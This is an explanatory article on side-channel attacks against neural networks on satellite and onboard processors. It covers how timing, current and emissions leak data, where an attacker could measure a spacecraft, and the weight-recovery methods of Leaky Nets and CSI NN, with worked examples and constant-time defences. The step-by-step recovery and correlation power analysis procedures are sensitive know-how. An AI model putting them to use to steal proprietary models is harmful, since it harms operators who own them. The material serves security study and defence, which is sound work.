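# Side-Channel Attacks on Neural Networks in Onboard and Space Processors

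## How chips leak information, and who could measure one on a spacecraft

A side-channel attack recovers secret information from the physical behaviour of the device that processes it, such as how long a computation takes, how much current the device draws, or what electromagnetic energy it gives off. The attacker doesn't need a password or a software bug. Cryptographers have studied these attacks since the 1990s because an encryption chip uses the same short secret key repeatedly, and each use gives an attacker another chance to take measurements. A chip that runs a neural network similarly applies the same large set of learned numbers to every image or sentence it receives, and researchers have recovered some of those numbers from chips in laboratories. Satellites now carry the same kinds of chips to sort and interpret images before sending data to the ground. How well the attacks would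 work on a satellite depends on how strongly the chip's physical behaviour varies with its data, and on who can get an instrument close enough to record it.

### What a neuron computes

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, in successive layers. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, which is a number that the network learned in training. It adds up the products, adds one more learned number, the bias, and puts the total through a fixed formula called the activation function. With inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b, the output is

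y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A small processor computes this sum one term at a time and keeps the running total in a register called the accumulator. For a neuron with weights 2 and −1, a bias of 1, and inputs 3 and 5, the accumulator goes from 0 to 6, then to 1, then to 2. ReLU, a common activation function, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves others unchanged, so this neuron outputs 2. This output is called an activation, and one layer passes its activations to the next during inference, when the trained network is run. A full network repeats these steps thousands to billions of times for each input.

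The network's parameters are its weights and biases, which are learned in training. Someone who obtains them can run a copy of the network without collecting the data or paying for the training. They can also study the copy in private to find inputs that fool it, such as a paint pattern that a satellite's classifier mistakes for bare ground.

A network's architecture consists of the types and sizes of its layers, the dimensions of its filters, and its activation functions. It is usually less valuable than the weights, since many designers start from published architectures. But an attacker who wants the weights has to know how many there are and where each one belongs, so attackers tend to recover the architecture first.

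The model's inputs are a separate secret and often belong to someone else. On an Earth-observation satellite, the inputs are images. If the onboard model accepts questions in plain English, they also include those questions, which reveal what the operator is looking for.

### Why time, current and emissions follow the data

Execution time can leak information because a processor's clock ticks at a steady rate, so a computation with more steps takes longer. A software routine may take one path for a negative total and another for a positive one, or need extra steps to multiply certain numbers. A large layer also takes longer than a small one on almost any hardware.

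Current depends on data for a more basic reason. A digital chip represents each bit as a voltage on a wire or a transistor gate, and each of these behaves as a tiny capacitor. To turn a 0 into a 1, the circuit draws a packet of charge from the power supply; to turn the 1 back into a 0, it drains that charge to ground. A bit that keeps its value costs almost nothing. Engineers write the average switching power as

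P = αCV²f

where C is the capacitance, V the supply voltage, f the clock frequency and α the fraction of the capacitance that switches on each tick. The designer fixes C, V and f. The data help to determine α.

An attacker can calculate this effect using two counts. The Hamming weight of a value is the number of 1-bits in it, and the Hamming distance between two values is the number of bits that flip when one replaces the other. In the example above, the accumulator went from 6 to 1, which is 0110 to 0001 in four-bit binary. The new value has a Hamming weight of 1, but three bits flipped, so the Hamming distance is 3. When one value overwrites another in a register, the current tends to vary with the distance. If the circuit resets its wires to zero before each transfer, the two counts are equal, so the attacker needs only the weight. A formula like this, which predicts a measurement from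 a value inside the chip, is called a leakage model.

Neither count uniquely identifies a value. Suppose an attacker knows that the input is 3 and wants to know if the weight is 2 or 3. The product is either 6 or 9, in binary 0110 or 1001, and both have two 1s. With an input of 5, the products are 10 and 15, or 1010 and 1111, which have two and four 1s. Trying a few more known inputs will usually separate the candidates, but not always. Doubling a binary number shifts its digits to the left without changing how many 1s it has, so the Hamming weight of the product never separates a weight of 2 from a weight of 4, and the attacker has to look at a later step such as the running total.

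A chip's electromagnetic emissions come from the current in its wiring, which creates a magnetic field that changes as the current does. A small coil held over the package picks up these changes. A measurement on the supply line combines the activity of the whole chip, while a coil can pick up more from the part directly beneath it.

Engineers routinely infer a device's state from its supply current for purposes other than attacks. *Recent Radiation Test Results on COTS AI Edge Processing ASICs* (Casey, Wyrwas and Austin, 2022) describes a NASA test in which six Intel neural-network sticks shared one power supply under gamma radiation. The total current fell in multiples of roughly 120 to 130 milliamps, the amount one stick draws, and the team took this as a sign that individual sticks were cutting out. Power draw also shows when a model is running. According to Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt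 is building local AI for space with Gemma*, an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano on the ground drew about 4 watts at rest and about 11 watts while a small language model generated text.

Those signals are coarse. One weight changes the total current only slightly, and the signal-to-noise ratio compares the strength of this data-dependent change with everything else in the measurement. A microcontroller that performs one multiplication at a time lets an attacker observe each one fairly clearly. An AI accelerator such as Google's Edge TPU uses a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that all work on the same clock tick and pass results to their neighbours, so the signals from many weights overlap.

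Attackers can use such measurements in three ways, all of which rely on traces. A trace is a recording of a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emission over time while it computes. In simple power analysis, the attacker reads operations or values directly from the shape or timing of one or a few traces. In correlation power analysis, the attacker predicts the leakage for each candidate for a secret value and correlates the predictions with many traces, much as the inputs 3 and 5 were used to test the weights 2 and 3. In a profiled or template attack, the attacker first learns how known values leak on a device they control, then looks for the same patterns in traces from the target.

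### AI chips that have flown, and chips tested for flight

For most of the space age, flight processors were too slow for neural networks, so the question of running them onboard hardly came up. These processors include the RAD750, a hardened version of a 1990s desktop processor that controls NASA's Curiosity and Perseverance rovers at no more than about 200 megahertz, and the LEON family, which began at the European Space Agency. Radiation-hardened parts like these survive doses and particle strikes that would upset or destroy ordinary electronics. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models on Myriad and Snapdragon Processors for Space Applications* (Dunkel, Swope and colleagues) explains that flight computers are based on much older designs for reliability. NASA ran autonomy software on a hardened processor, the Mongoose-V, aboard its Earth Observing-1 satellite, but *NASA SpaceCube Edge TPU SmallSat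 Card for Autonomous Operations* (Goodwill, Crum and colleagues, 2021) concludes that such processors restrict a mission to the simpler kinds of machine learning.

Mission designers have therefore turned to commercial chips, starting with Intel's Movidius line. The European satellite PhiSat-1, launched in September 2020, carried a Movidius Myriad 2 in its HyperScout-2 camera and used onboard processing to discard cloudy images (*Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions*, 2026). On 20 February 2021, a supply ship took two of the newer Myriad X chips to the International Space Station, along with two boards carrying the Qualcomm Snapdragon 855, a phone processor. They ran inside Hewlett Packard Enterprise's Spaceborne Computer-2. Dunkel and colleagues ran image classifiers and other networks on them and found no difference between the outputs in orbit and on the ground.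 None of these chips was radiation-hardened, and the team notes that placing them inside Spaceborne Computer-2 did not make them space-grade.

Google's Edge TPU reached NASA hardware in the same year. Goodwill and colleagues designed SC-LEARN, a card with three Edge TPUs controlled by a separate host processor, small enough for a CubeSat (a satellite built from 10-centimetre cubes). Their 2021 paper describes a plan to fly the card on the space station in an experiment called SCENIC, alongside a Myriad X and a neural-network accelerator built in an FPGA. An FPGA is a chip whose logic circuits engineers configure after manufacture. The paper isn't evidence that the flight took place.

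Casey and colleagues presented radiation results for the Edge TPU and the Myriad X in June 2022, after the team behind an instrument for a Venus mission had asked about both. Under power, the Edge TPU modules worked normally up to a dose of 25 kilorads and lost their USB connection after 30. The Intel sticks containing the Myriad X failed at somewhat lower doses, apparently because of other parts on the stick. Neither chip suffered latch-up, a potentially destructive short circuit that a particle strike can set off. From heavy-ion tests, the team predicted that particles would interrupt the Intel stick about once in 12 days and the Edge TPU about once in two months, in a geosynchronous or interplanetary orbit at solar minimum. Radiation ratings, for hardened and commercial processors alike, measure whether a chip keeps giving correct answers, not how much information it leaks while doing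 so.

Nvidia's Jetson boards, small modules with a graphics processor, are the most capable embedded parts now in orbit. On 16 April 2026, a spacecraft in low Earth orbit used Google's Gemma 3 model to classify each scene it captured and describe it in words. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026) calls this the first known case of a vision-language model working entirely onboard. The satellite was YAM-9, operated by Loft Orbital, and the processor was a Jetson Orin AGX, according to Gadget Review's *A Satellite Just Learned to Search Its Own Imagery in Real Time*. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) supplied the software.

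No Jetson has yet operated in lunar orbit. NVIDIA announced that Firefly Aerospace "Operates NVIDIA Jetson in Lunar Orbit for the First Time", but the article describes a future flight, Blue Ghost Mission 2, with a launch target of late 2026. Firefly Aerospace's *Blue Ghost Mission 3*, a web page that describes Mission 2 despite its title, now gives a later date of no earlier than 2027. On Mission 2, the Jetson will process images aboard Elytra, the spacecraft that stays in lunar orbit after releasing the lander.

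Data-centre hardware has followed embedded chips into orbit. The satellite Starcloud-1 carries Nvidia H100 graphics processors. Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that in October 2026 Google launched a prototype for Project Suncatcher, its plan for computing in orbit, with four of its Tensor Processing Units aboard. These are much larger relatives of the Edge TPU. At the end of that month, Beals (2026), in *We've received our first response from the Project Suncatcher prototype satellite*, announced the satellite's first output, a haiku produced with Gemma 4. The software company Satlyt has also put a compressed version of Gemma 3 on a satellite to summarise error logs.

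Which models a satellite runs matters as much to an attacker as which chips it uses. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models, so an attacker gains nothing by extracting them from YAM-9 unless the operator has retrained them. The input is still secret on such a satellite. A classifier that an operator has trained on its own data for a confidential mission is a more natural target for weight extraction.

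The move to commercial parts also makes profiling easier. Anyone can buy a Jetson or a Myriad X and spend months learning how it leaks, whereas a RAD750 is expensive and hard to get. A ground copy also closely reproduces the flight unit's numerical results. Besides the match that Dunkel and colleagues found, *First On-Orbit Demonstration of a Geospatial Foundation Model* (2025) describes a network on the space station whose results differed from those on the ground only by negligible rounding. The traces may still differ, because a chip's leakage also depends on the board around it, the power delivery network (the shared wiring and regulators that supply its current) and the temperature, all of which can differ between a development kit and a flight unit.

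### Where an attacker could measure

The Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises government space programmes, maintains SPARTA, a public catalogue of attacks on spacecraft. Its entry EX-0015, *Side-Channel Attack* (2022), covers the passive measurements described above and also active attacks, in which an attacker disturbs the chip with a voltage glitch or a laser and learns from the resulting errors. According to the entry, an attacker could collect data during ground assembly and test, through compromised hardware already in the signal path, or from close by in orbit. The main targets it lists are encryption modules, software-defined radios and FPGA pipelines, boot loaders and bus controllers. The entry does not name neural networks, but an accelerator of the kind planned for SCENIC would count as an FPGA pipeline.

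A chip is by far easiest to measure during ground assembly and test. A technician or an intruder can put a probe directly on the board, choose the inputs and repeat the run as often as necessary. Either could also measure a test unit instead of the flight unit. Before the space station experiment, JPL and the company Ubotica tested the networks on their own processors, JPL tested them again on HPE's ground testbed, and HPE ran them on a second testbed before sending them up. Each of these machines held the same weights on the same type of chip. A person with this much access might simply copy the model file, so a side channel matters most when the file is encrypted or when the person is allowed to run the model but not read it.

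Compromised hardware, whether an altered component or a legitimate one under hostile control, stays with the spacecraft after launch. Some boards already contain a suitable kind of sensor. On SC-LEARN, a current-sense amplifier monitors the supply of each Edge TPU so that the card can cut the power when a particle strike causes a surge. Such a sensor may be far too slow to resolve single multiplications, and may show little beyond which accelerator is busy. An attacker would also have to send the measurements to the ground. The CubeSat radio in one 2017 design sent 2,400 bits per second during a ten-minute pass, or at most 180 kilobytes, which is less than a single trace of a million samples. Newer satellites have much faster links, but large uploads of unexplained data attract attention, so an implant would probably have to do most of the analysis onboard.

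A co-located payload could also measure a chip, though the SPARTA entry does not list this possibility separately. Many spacecraft carry hosted payloads, which are instruments or computers that belong to someone other than the satellite's owner. Schnautz (2026), in *Firefly Aerospace Adds QASCOM as Commercial Customer on Elytra for Lunar Orbit*, announced in November that a navigation receiver the company QASCOM developed for the Italian Space Agency will fly on the side of an Elytra spacecraft no earlier than 2028. The same Elytra will take pictures for Firefly's own imaging service. Nothing suggests that either party would spy on the other, but their electronics will sit close together for months and share one spacecraft's power system. Unlike a hidden implant, a hosted payload is authorised to be there and usually has its own share of the downlink. How much it could measure from a neighbouring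 chip depends on how well the spacecraft's designers have separated the power supplies and shielded the boxes.

The last vantage point is another spacecraft. The Aerospace Corporation's *Side-Channel Exfiltration* (EXF-0002, 2022) includes a sub-technique on electromagnetic leakage, which covers both near-field probes during testing and "proximity receivers" in orbit. It lists cable harnesses, radio front ends and poorly shielded enclosures among the possible leakage paths. Close to a chip, the magnetic field of a small current loop weakens with the cube of the distance, so a coil ten times farther away receives a signal a thousand times weaker. Beyond about half a metre, a signal at 100 megahertz travels as an ordinary radio wave, which weakens only in proportion to distance. A receiver outside the spacecraft could therefore conceivably pick up a signal, but it would get one faint mixture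 of everything onboard, through a metal structure, while holding its position beside a moving target. It seems much more likely to detect that a processor is active than to distinguish one weight from another.

### The argument that orbit protects a chip

*SpaceTEE* (Michalevsky and Winetraub, 2017) proposed using CubeSats as tamper-proof computers, because physical access to an orbiting satellite is so difficult and expensive. The paper's example is a satellite that signs digital certificates, whose security depends on a private key that must never leave the hardware. On Earth, the best-protected devices for storing such keys surround the circuits with sensors that detect intrusion. In orbit, distance would protect the key instead. Anti-satellite weapons can destroy a satellite but not capture it, so an attack with one would interrupt the service without revealing the key.

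Michalevsky and Winetraub treat side-channel attacks as a reason to put a computer in orbit. They cite attacks that recovered secrets without opening the computer's case, some from as far as tens of metres away. At that range, an attacker would have to bring a spacecraft close to the satellite. They accept that this may become easier as spaceflight gets cheaper, and they propose surveillance in response. NORAD, the US and Canadian air defence command, tracks objects as small as a baseball, so the operator can check every day for approaching objects and stop trusting the key if one comes near. To guard against tampering before launch, they suggest coating the computer in tape and measuring the satellite's moment of inertia, then comparing that figure with how the satellite rotates in orbit, since added hardware would change the result. They concede that the method needs further analysis.

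The argument works well for the secret it was designed for, a private key, largely because the satellite generates that key after launch. No copy has ever existed on Earth, so an attacker at the test bench finds nothing to measure. Neural network weights, however, start on the ground. Engineers train them there, test them on ground copies of the hardware and upload them, and the plan for SC-LEARN was to repeat that cycle with each new batch of images. Operators also can't revoke a stolen network as they can a key, so it keeps working for whoever has it.

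The SpaceTEE argument fits inputs better. An image that a satellite takes and processes onboard exists only in orbit until it is sent to Earth, so until then an attacker has to be on the spacecraft or beside it. But the argument holds only if everything aboard can be trusted. To save money, Michalevsky and Winetraub suggest putting two of their signing computers in one CubeSat, each with its own antenna, transceiver and processor but with a shared power supply. If the two computers had different owners, information could leak between them through that supply.

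SPARTA describes how a side-channel measurement of a spacecraft could work but does not report a case of one. Its risk scores are 14 in the highest of three categories and 9 in the other two, and it labels them "notional". A lack of reported cases would be weak evidence of safety, because a passive measurement does not change how the chip runs. An operator whose network leaked from a test bench two years before launch would have no particular reason to notice.

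## Recovering weights from execution time on microcontrollers

An attacker at a test bench can work out the weights of some networks by timing their arithmetic. Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) did this in *Leaky Nets* on three small processors: the 8-bit ATmega328P of the Arduino Uno, an Arm Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip. None has a floating-point unit, the circuit that handles numbers with fractions, so they do that arithmetic in software as a long series of simpler steps.

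Méndez Real and Salvador (2021), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks*, describe a common kind of attacker who has a legal copy of a trained network but can't see its architecture or weights. Maji and colleagues assume the attacker has already recovered the architecture by other means and can feed the network any input it accepts.

The experiment timed single operations by placing a 10-ohm resistor in the chip's supply line and recording the current 250 million times a second. Multiplications, additions and activation functions each leave a recognisable shape in the trace, so the attacker can see where one ends and the next begins. The attack therefore needs a probe on the board, even though it recovers the weights from timing. An attacker who knew only the network's total execution time could not use it.

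The test setup was also more controlled than most real devices. The firmware signalled the start and end of each computation, and the chip's peripherals stayed idle during it. The team argues that idle peripherals are realistic because a microcontroller usually collects its data before running the network. A flight computer that handles telemetry while running a network would produce noisier traces.

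### Two operations that take a variable time

Computers store a fractional number as a sign, a mantissa between 1 and 2, and an exponent, so 0.26 becomes 1.04 × 2⁻². To multiply two of them, the software multiplies the mantissas, adds the exponents and, if necessary, brings the new mantissa back between 1 and 2. Multiplying 1.25 by 1.25 gives 1.5625, which needs no correction, but 1.5 times 1.5 gives 2.25, so the software has to halve the result and add 1 to the exponent. Maji and colleagues attribute the timing leak mainly to the requirement that every intermediate result return to this standard format. On the ATmega328P, a multiplication took about 148 clock cycles on average. The exact count depended on the two mantissas but not on the exponents.

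One timing does not identify a weight's mantissa, because many pairs of input and weight mantissas take equally long to multiply. But an attacker can multiply the same weight by many known inputs and use the list of timings to identify the mantissa. The inputs in these experiments are whole numbers from 0 to 255, like the brightness values in an image, and those from 128 to 255 supply 128 different mantissas. The team timed all of them against 128 possible weight mantissas, and no two weight mantissas produced the same list. To identify an unknown weight's mantissa, the attacker finds the closest match to its list in a table of these timings. The table distinguishes only the top 7 of the mantissa's 23 bits, which causes an error of less than 1% in the recovered weight. Each type of processor needs its own table.

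The second leak is in the ReLU, whose code branches on the sign of the neuron's total. On the ATmega328P, the ReLU took 68 cycles for a positive total and 61 for a negative one. On the RISC-V chip, the difference was one cycle. The attacker learns only the sign of the total from each run, but can change the inputs until the sign flips.

### One neuron, worked through

An example neuron in the paper has five weights. The first is 1.0390 × 2⁻², or about 0.26, and the bias is −1.5906 × 2⁵, or about −50.9. The attacker recovers the first weight's mantissa as 1.0391 from the multiplication timings, but not its sign or exponent.

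The attacker now sets every input to zero, which leaves only the bias, and the ReLU timing shows that it is negative. Then the attacker raises the first input one step at a time. At 195 the total is 195 × 0.25975 − 50.8992, or about −0.25. At 196 it is about +0.01, and the timing flips. This value is the zero-crossing input. The total there is almost exactly zero, so

b ≈ −196 × w₁

The first weight must also be positive, because it overcomes a negative bias. Its exponent is still unknown, so the attacker sets it to 0. That makes the weight 1.0391 × 2⁰ and the bias −196 × 1.0391, which is −203.7 or −1.5911 × 2⁷. Both values are four times too large but otherwise correct to within 0.05%.

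The attacker then puts the other weights on the same scale. The fourth weight has a crossing at 173, so it must be about 196/173, or 1.13, times as large as the first. Its mantissa is 1.1797, and the only exponent that fits is the one the attacker gave the first weight. Because the mantissa supplies the precision, the attacker needs the crossing only to choose the right power of two, and an error of one step in the crossing rarely matters.

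The second weight has the same sign as the bias, so raising its input alone can never change the sign of the total. The attacker instead holds the first input at 255, which makes the total positive, and raises the second input until the total turns negative, at 74. The third and fifth weights are too small to flip the sign, either alone or with the first input at 255. For each of them, the attacker holds its input at 255 and raises the first input again to see where the total now crosses zero. The direction of the shift gives the weight's sign, and its size gives the exponent. The third weight moves the crossing from 196 up to 213, so it is negative, while the fifth moves it down to 188, so it is positive.

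| Parameter | True value | Crossing | Recovered value | Recovered ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.2598 | 196 | 1.0391 | 4.00 |
| Second weight | −0.2088 | 74 | −0.8321 | 3.99 |
| Third weight | −0.01696 | 213 | −0.06787 | 4.00 |
| Fourth weight | 0.2951 | 173 | 1.1797 | 4.00 |
| Fifth weight | 0.00879 | 188 | 0.03516 | 4.00 |
| Bias | −50.90 | n/a | −203.7 | 4.00 |

A weight less than about 1/255 as large as the first would shift the crossing by less than one step, so its exponent would stay uncertain. However, such a weight has little effect on the output.

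### How much the factor of four matters

Multiplying a neuron's total by a positive factor c doesn't change its sign, so

ReLU(c × total) = c × ReLU(total)

The copied neuron therefore outputs exactly four times the correct value. To attack the second layer, the attacker calculates the first layer's activations from the recovered parameters, builds new timing tables for those values and repeats the procedure. The activations are four times too large, so the second layer's weights come out correspondingly smaller and the error cancels. The tables still work because the unknown factor is always a power of two, which leaves the mantissas unchanged. Each neuron can have its own factor without affecting the result.

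After the last layer, there are no more weights to absorb the factor. A network that sorts images chooses the class with the highest score, and multiplying all the scores by the same factor doesn't change which is highest. Unequal factors might change it. For example, true scores of 3 and 5, multiplied by 4 and 1, become 12 and 5. Maji and colleagues treat the factors as harmless for this comparison, which is safe only if all the output neurons have the same factor. They also point out that the comparison and activation functions such as the sigmoid leak information through their own timing, which an attacker can use to find the missing factors.

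Even if all of the copy's scores are off by the same factor, its probabilities are wrong. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, converts scores of 2 and 1 into 73% and 27%. If the copy's scores are four times as large, softmax gives 98% and 2%, so the copy picks the same class but assigns it far too high a probability.

The team tested the method on a two-layer network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, and recovered every weight and bias to within 1%. A deep network would probably be harder to attack, since any error in one layer's weights carries over into the activations the attacker calculates for the next.

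### Whole-number and binary networks

Many networks on small processors use whole numbers (fixed-point arithmetic) instead of floating-point numbers, because the chip can multiply whole numbers directly. This removes the mantissa leak, but the ReLU still reveals the sign, and the attacker can use the zero crossings alone. In the paper's example, the weights have 4 bits and the bias has 8. The attacker calculates in advance where the total will cross zero for every possible pair of weight and bias.

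The example neuron has a bias of 108. When the attacker raises one input at a time from zero, the neuron's total reaches or passes zero at inputs of 108, 36, 18, 16 and 14 for the negative weights −1, −3, −6, −7 and −8. Only a bias of 108 fits all five crossings. To find the positive weights, the attacker holds the input of the −1 weight at 200, so that the total starts at −92. Weights of 2, 4 and 5 then produce crossings at 46, 23 and 19, while a weight of zero never produces one. The values in this table come from arithmetic alone, so they apply to any chip whose ReLU leaks.

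Maji and colleagues concede that the crossings often fit more than one set of parameters, and the attacker must then try further combinations of inputs. They chose 4-bit weights for ease of demonstration, and larger weights would make the ambiguity worse. For example, with a bias of 108, weights of −60 and −70 both produce a crossing at an input of 2.

Binary networks, whose weights are all 1 or −1, are the easiest target. Negating the input to multiply by −1 takes extra cycles, so the attacker can read every weight directly from the timing and needs crossings only for the bias. The attack recovered every parameter exactly on whole-number and binary versions of the digit network.

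### Code that always takes the same time

The same paper proposes constant-time replacements for both operations. For multiplication, the software stores all the weights in a layer relative to the largest exponent among them, for example as 1.75, −0.66 and 0.25, and then treats them as whole numbers. This removes the need to correct mantissas and reduces each weight from four bytes to three. For the ReLU, the software uses the sign bit to make a one-byte mask, which is all 0s for a negative total and all 1s otherwise. A bitwise AND of the mask and the total gives the ReLU's output, always in the same number of steps.

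| Clock cycles, before → after | ATmega328P | Cortex-M0+ | RISC-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One floating-point multiplication (average before) | 148 → 300 | 201 → 59 | 147 → 8 |
| 25 multiply-and-add steps | 6,828 → 8,541 | 8,406 → 2,258 | 7,530 → 209 |
| Floating-point ReLU | 56–68 → 36 | 87–90 → 10 | 56–77 → 6 |
| Whole-number ReLU | 7–10 → 19 | 1–2 → 9 | 2–3 → 6 |

The 8-bit chip takes about 25% longer for a run of 25 steps. The two 32-bit chips get faster, the RISC-V one by a factor of 36, mostly because of their hardware multipliers, which the floating-point library used poorly. A designer who had already switched to integer arithmetic would see no such gain. The ReLU would become several times slower on the Cortex-M0+, though a neuron runs it only once for many multiplications.

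Maji and colleagues warn that constant timing may not stop statistical attacks on power draw. When they ran correlation power analysis on the protected integer multiplication on the ATmega328P, they recovered both the sign and the size of a weight. The protected ReLU also has a weakness because its mask is either all 0s or all 1s, which differ as much as possible in Hamming weight. After about 25 measurements, the power traces for positive and negative totals differed by more than the usual threshold in leakage tests. An attacker could probably still find zero crossings on the protected chip by looking at the height of the trace instead of its length.

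### Flight processors with floating-point hardware

Floating-point units remove much of the first leak. Frontgrade Gaisler's *GR740* (2024), the manual for a space-grade processor in the LEON family, lists four cycles for every floating-point addition, multiplication and comparison. It lists data-dependent durations only for double-precision division and square root, which a neuron with a ReLU doesn't use. This suggests that the mantissa attack would fail on a GR740, though the evidence is a specification, not an experiment.

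However, it would fail only if the software uses the floating-point unit. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, 2026) attacked an Arm Cortex-M4 with floating-point hardware through its power draw, but the firmware used the default compiler setting and did all its floating-point arithmetic in software.

The ReLU leak depends more on the program than on the chip. A comparison may always take four cycles, but if the code then jumps to one of two branches, the total time can still differ. If the ReLU changes branch when the input reaches 196, the bias is between 195 and 196 times the weight, so the attacker knows the ratio to within about half a percent without using information from the mantissas. Estimates for the smallest weights would be much rougher.

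Floating-point hardware can also leak information through timing. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep Neural Networks Using Floating-Point Timing Side-Channels*, Gongye, Fei and Wahl used subnormal numbers, values too close to zero for the standard format (below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸). On an Intel i7 desktop processor, a multiplication normally took 10 cycles, but one with a subnormal result took 124. The attacker shrinks an input until the multiplication slows down. At that point, the input times the weight is about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, so dividing this value by the input gives the weight's magnitude.

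Gongye and colleagues recovered all the parameters of a digit-reading network in under an hour, and the copy matched the original's accuracy of 96.04%. They assumed that the attacker could time each layer, which is easier than timing each operation. The attacker must also see the network's output and feed it numbers of around 10⁻³⁶, so the attack wouldn't work on a network that accepts only whole-number pixel values. They saw a weaker version of the timing effect on an Arm Cortex-A9. As a defence, they suggest disabling subnormal numbers, though this would lose some accuracy.

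The GR740's floating-point unit already replaces subnormal results with zero. A subnormal input, however, interrupts the program, according to the application note *Handling denormalized numbers with the GRFPU* (2015) from Cobham Gaisler (now Frontgrade Gaisler). RTEMS and VxWorks, two operating systems common on spacecraft, treat this interruption as a fatal error. Linux instead performs the calculation in software, and the time this takes might again depend on the weight. A setting that makes the unit treat subnormal inputs as zero would remove this possible leak.

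Newer hardware can leak information through timing because of optimizations meant to make it faster. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) studied the matrix unit in an Intel server processor and confirmed that the older floating-point timing leaks were gone. But the unit worked faster on zeros. A thousand multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros and about 38,700 with all zeros. An unprivileged program on the same server used this difference to identify which of 64 weights in a single-layer network were zero, with complete accuracy after 50 minutes and without any probe. The attack did not recover the values of the nonzero weights. They found that keeping the matrix unit permanently active would hide the timing difference but increase power use by between 2.6% and 12.3%.

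## Recovering weights from power traces on microcontrollers

Constant-time code does not stop correlation power analysis (CPA), which tests guesses at a secret number against variations in a chip's current or emissions. Cryptographers developed CPA to recover encryption keys, and Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) applied it to neural networks in *CSI NN*. They attacked networks on two microcontrollers, a 32-bit Arm Cortex-M3 and the 8-bit ATmega328P that Maji and colleagues later timed. They opened the chip packages and recorded electromagnetic emissions with a small coil held over the circuits. Their attacker can choose the network's inputs but does not initially know its weights or architecture.

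### How correlation identifies a weight

A microcontroller's data bus, the shared wires between its processor and memory, resets to zero before each transfer, so its activity follows the Hamming weight of the value. Batina and colleagues targeted the moment when the chip writes the product of a known input and a secret weight to memory. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the network on n known inputs, x₁ to xₙ, and record a trace for each.
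2. List the candidates for the weight w.
3. For each candidate and each input, predict the leakage as the Hamming weight of the product, hᵢ = HW(w·xᵢ).
4. Take the measurement tᵢ at the same instant in every trace, and calculate the Pearson correlation between predictions and measurements:

   ρ(w) = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

   where h̄ and t̄ are averages over all the traces.
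5. Choose the candidate whose correlation is farthest from zero.

The attacker usually doesn't know in advance when the chip stores the product, so they apply the last two steps to every instant in a stretch of the trace.

Suppose a chip draws 3 milliamps plus 1 milliamp for each 1 in the product's binary form, with a little noise. The secret weight is 3, and the attacker's candidates are 2, 3 and 5. The last three columns show the product for each candidate and the number of 1s in it.

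| Input | Measured current (mA) | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 2 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 5 → 2 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 6 → 2 | 9 → 2 | 15 → 4 |
| 5 | 7.2 | 10 → 2 | 15 → 4 | 25 → 3 |
| 7 | 5.8 | 14 → 3 | 21 → 3 | 35 → 3 |
| **Correlation** | | 0.27 | 0.99 | −0.08 |

For candidate 3, the predictions average 2.75 and the measurements average 5.75. The numerator is 2.95 and the denominator is √(2.75 × 3.25) ≈ 2.99, so the correlation is 0.99. The attacker doesn't need to know the 3 milliamps or the 1 milliamp per bit, because adding the same amount to every measurement, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

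Four traces are enough here only because there are three candidates and little noise. With thousands of candidates, some wrong ones would match four measurements by chance. A candidate of 6 would tie with 3 no matter how many traces the attacker recorded, because 6 is double 3.

The weights in most of the CSI NN experiments were 32-bit floating-point numbers. The 8-bit chip stores each product one byte at a time, so an attacker can recover a weight in parts from the same set of traces. The first byte holds the sign and most of the exponent, and the second holds the last bit of the exponent and the top 7 bits of the mantissa. The other two bytes only add precision. *SCA Strikes Back*, a later summary of the work by Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, reports that about 200 traces were enough to identify the correct weight.

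In one result, the candidate with the highest correlation had some wrong bits but was still very close to the true weight. The weight was 0.89, whose mantissa begins with the bits 1100011, while the candidate's began with 1100100. That candidate stands for 0.890625, which is closer to 0.89 than the value of about 0.8867 obtained by keeping the correct bits and setting the rest to zero. Unlike an encryption key, which is useless with one wrong bit, a weight can be off by 0.0006 and rarely change what a network does.

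### Reading neurons, layers and activation functions

Both microcontrollers compute one neuron after another, so a trace clearly shows the structure of a small network. Each neuron appears as a run of similar peaks, one per multiplication, followed by a different pattern for the activation function. Batina and colleagues could count the neurons by eye in networks with one to three hidden layers of five or six neurons each.

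They identified the activation functions by how long each one took. They recorded 2,000 runs of each function on random inputs between −2 and 2:

| Activation function | Shortest (µs) | Average (µs) | Longest (µs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5.9 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Tanh | 52 | 185 | 211 |
| Sigmoid | 152 | 189 | 222 |
| Softmax | 724 | 814 | 877 |

Tanh and sigmoid take similar amounts of time on average, but their times vary with the input in different ways. An attacker who knows the inputs can tell the two functions apart by comparing these timing patterns.

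The boundaries between layers were harder to see, because the last neuron of one layer looks much like the first neuron of the next. Batina and colleagues used CPA to find them, attacking a neuron's weights twice, once assuming that the neuron receives the network's inputs and once assuming that it receives the outputs of the neurons already recovered. The wrong assumption produces wrong products for every candidate weight, so its best correlation is lower.

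### How good the copies were

The next experiments used larger networks on the Cortex-M3, whose traces were noisier. Recovering a floating-point weight took about twice as many traces as on the 8-bit chip.

| Network on the Cortex-M3 | Original accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier for side-channel traces, hidden layers of 50, 30, 20 and 50 neurons | 60.9% | 60.87% |
| MNIST digit classifier, four hidden layers of 200 neurons | 98.16% | 98.15% |
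| Convolutional network for small colour photographs, 8-bit weights | 78.47% | 78.11% |

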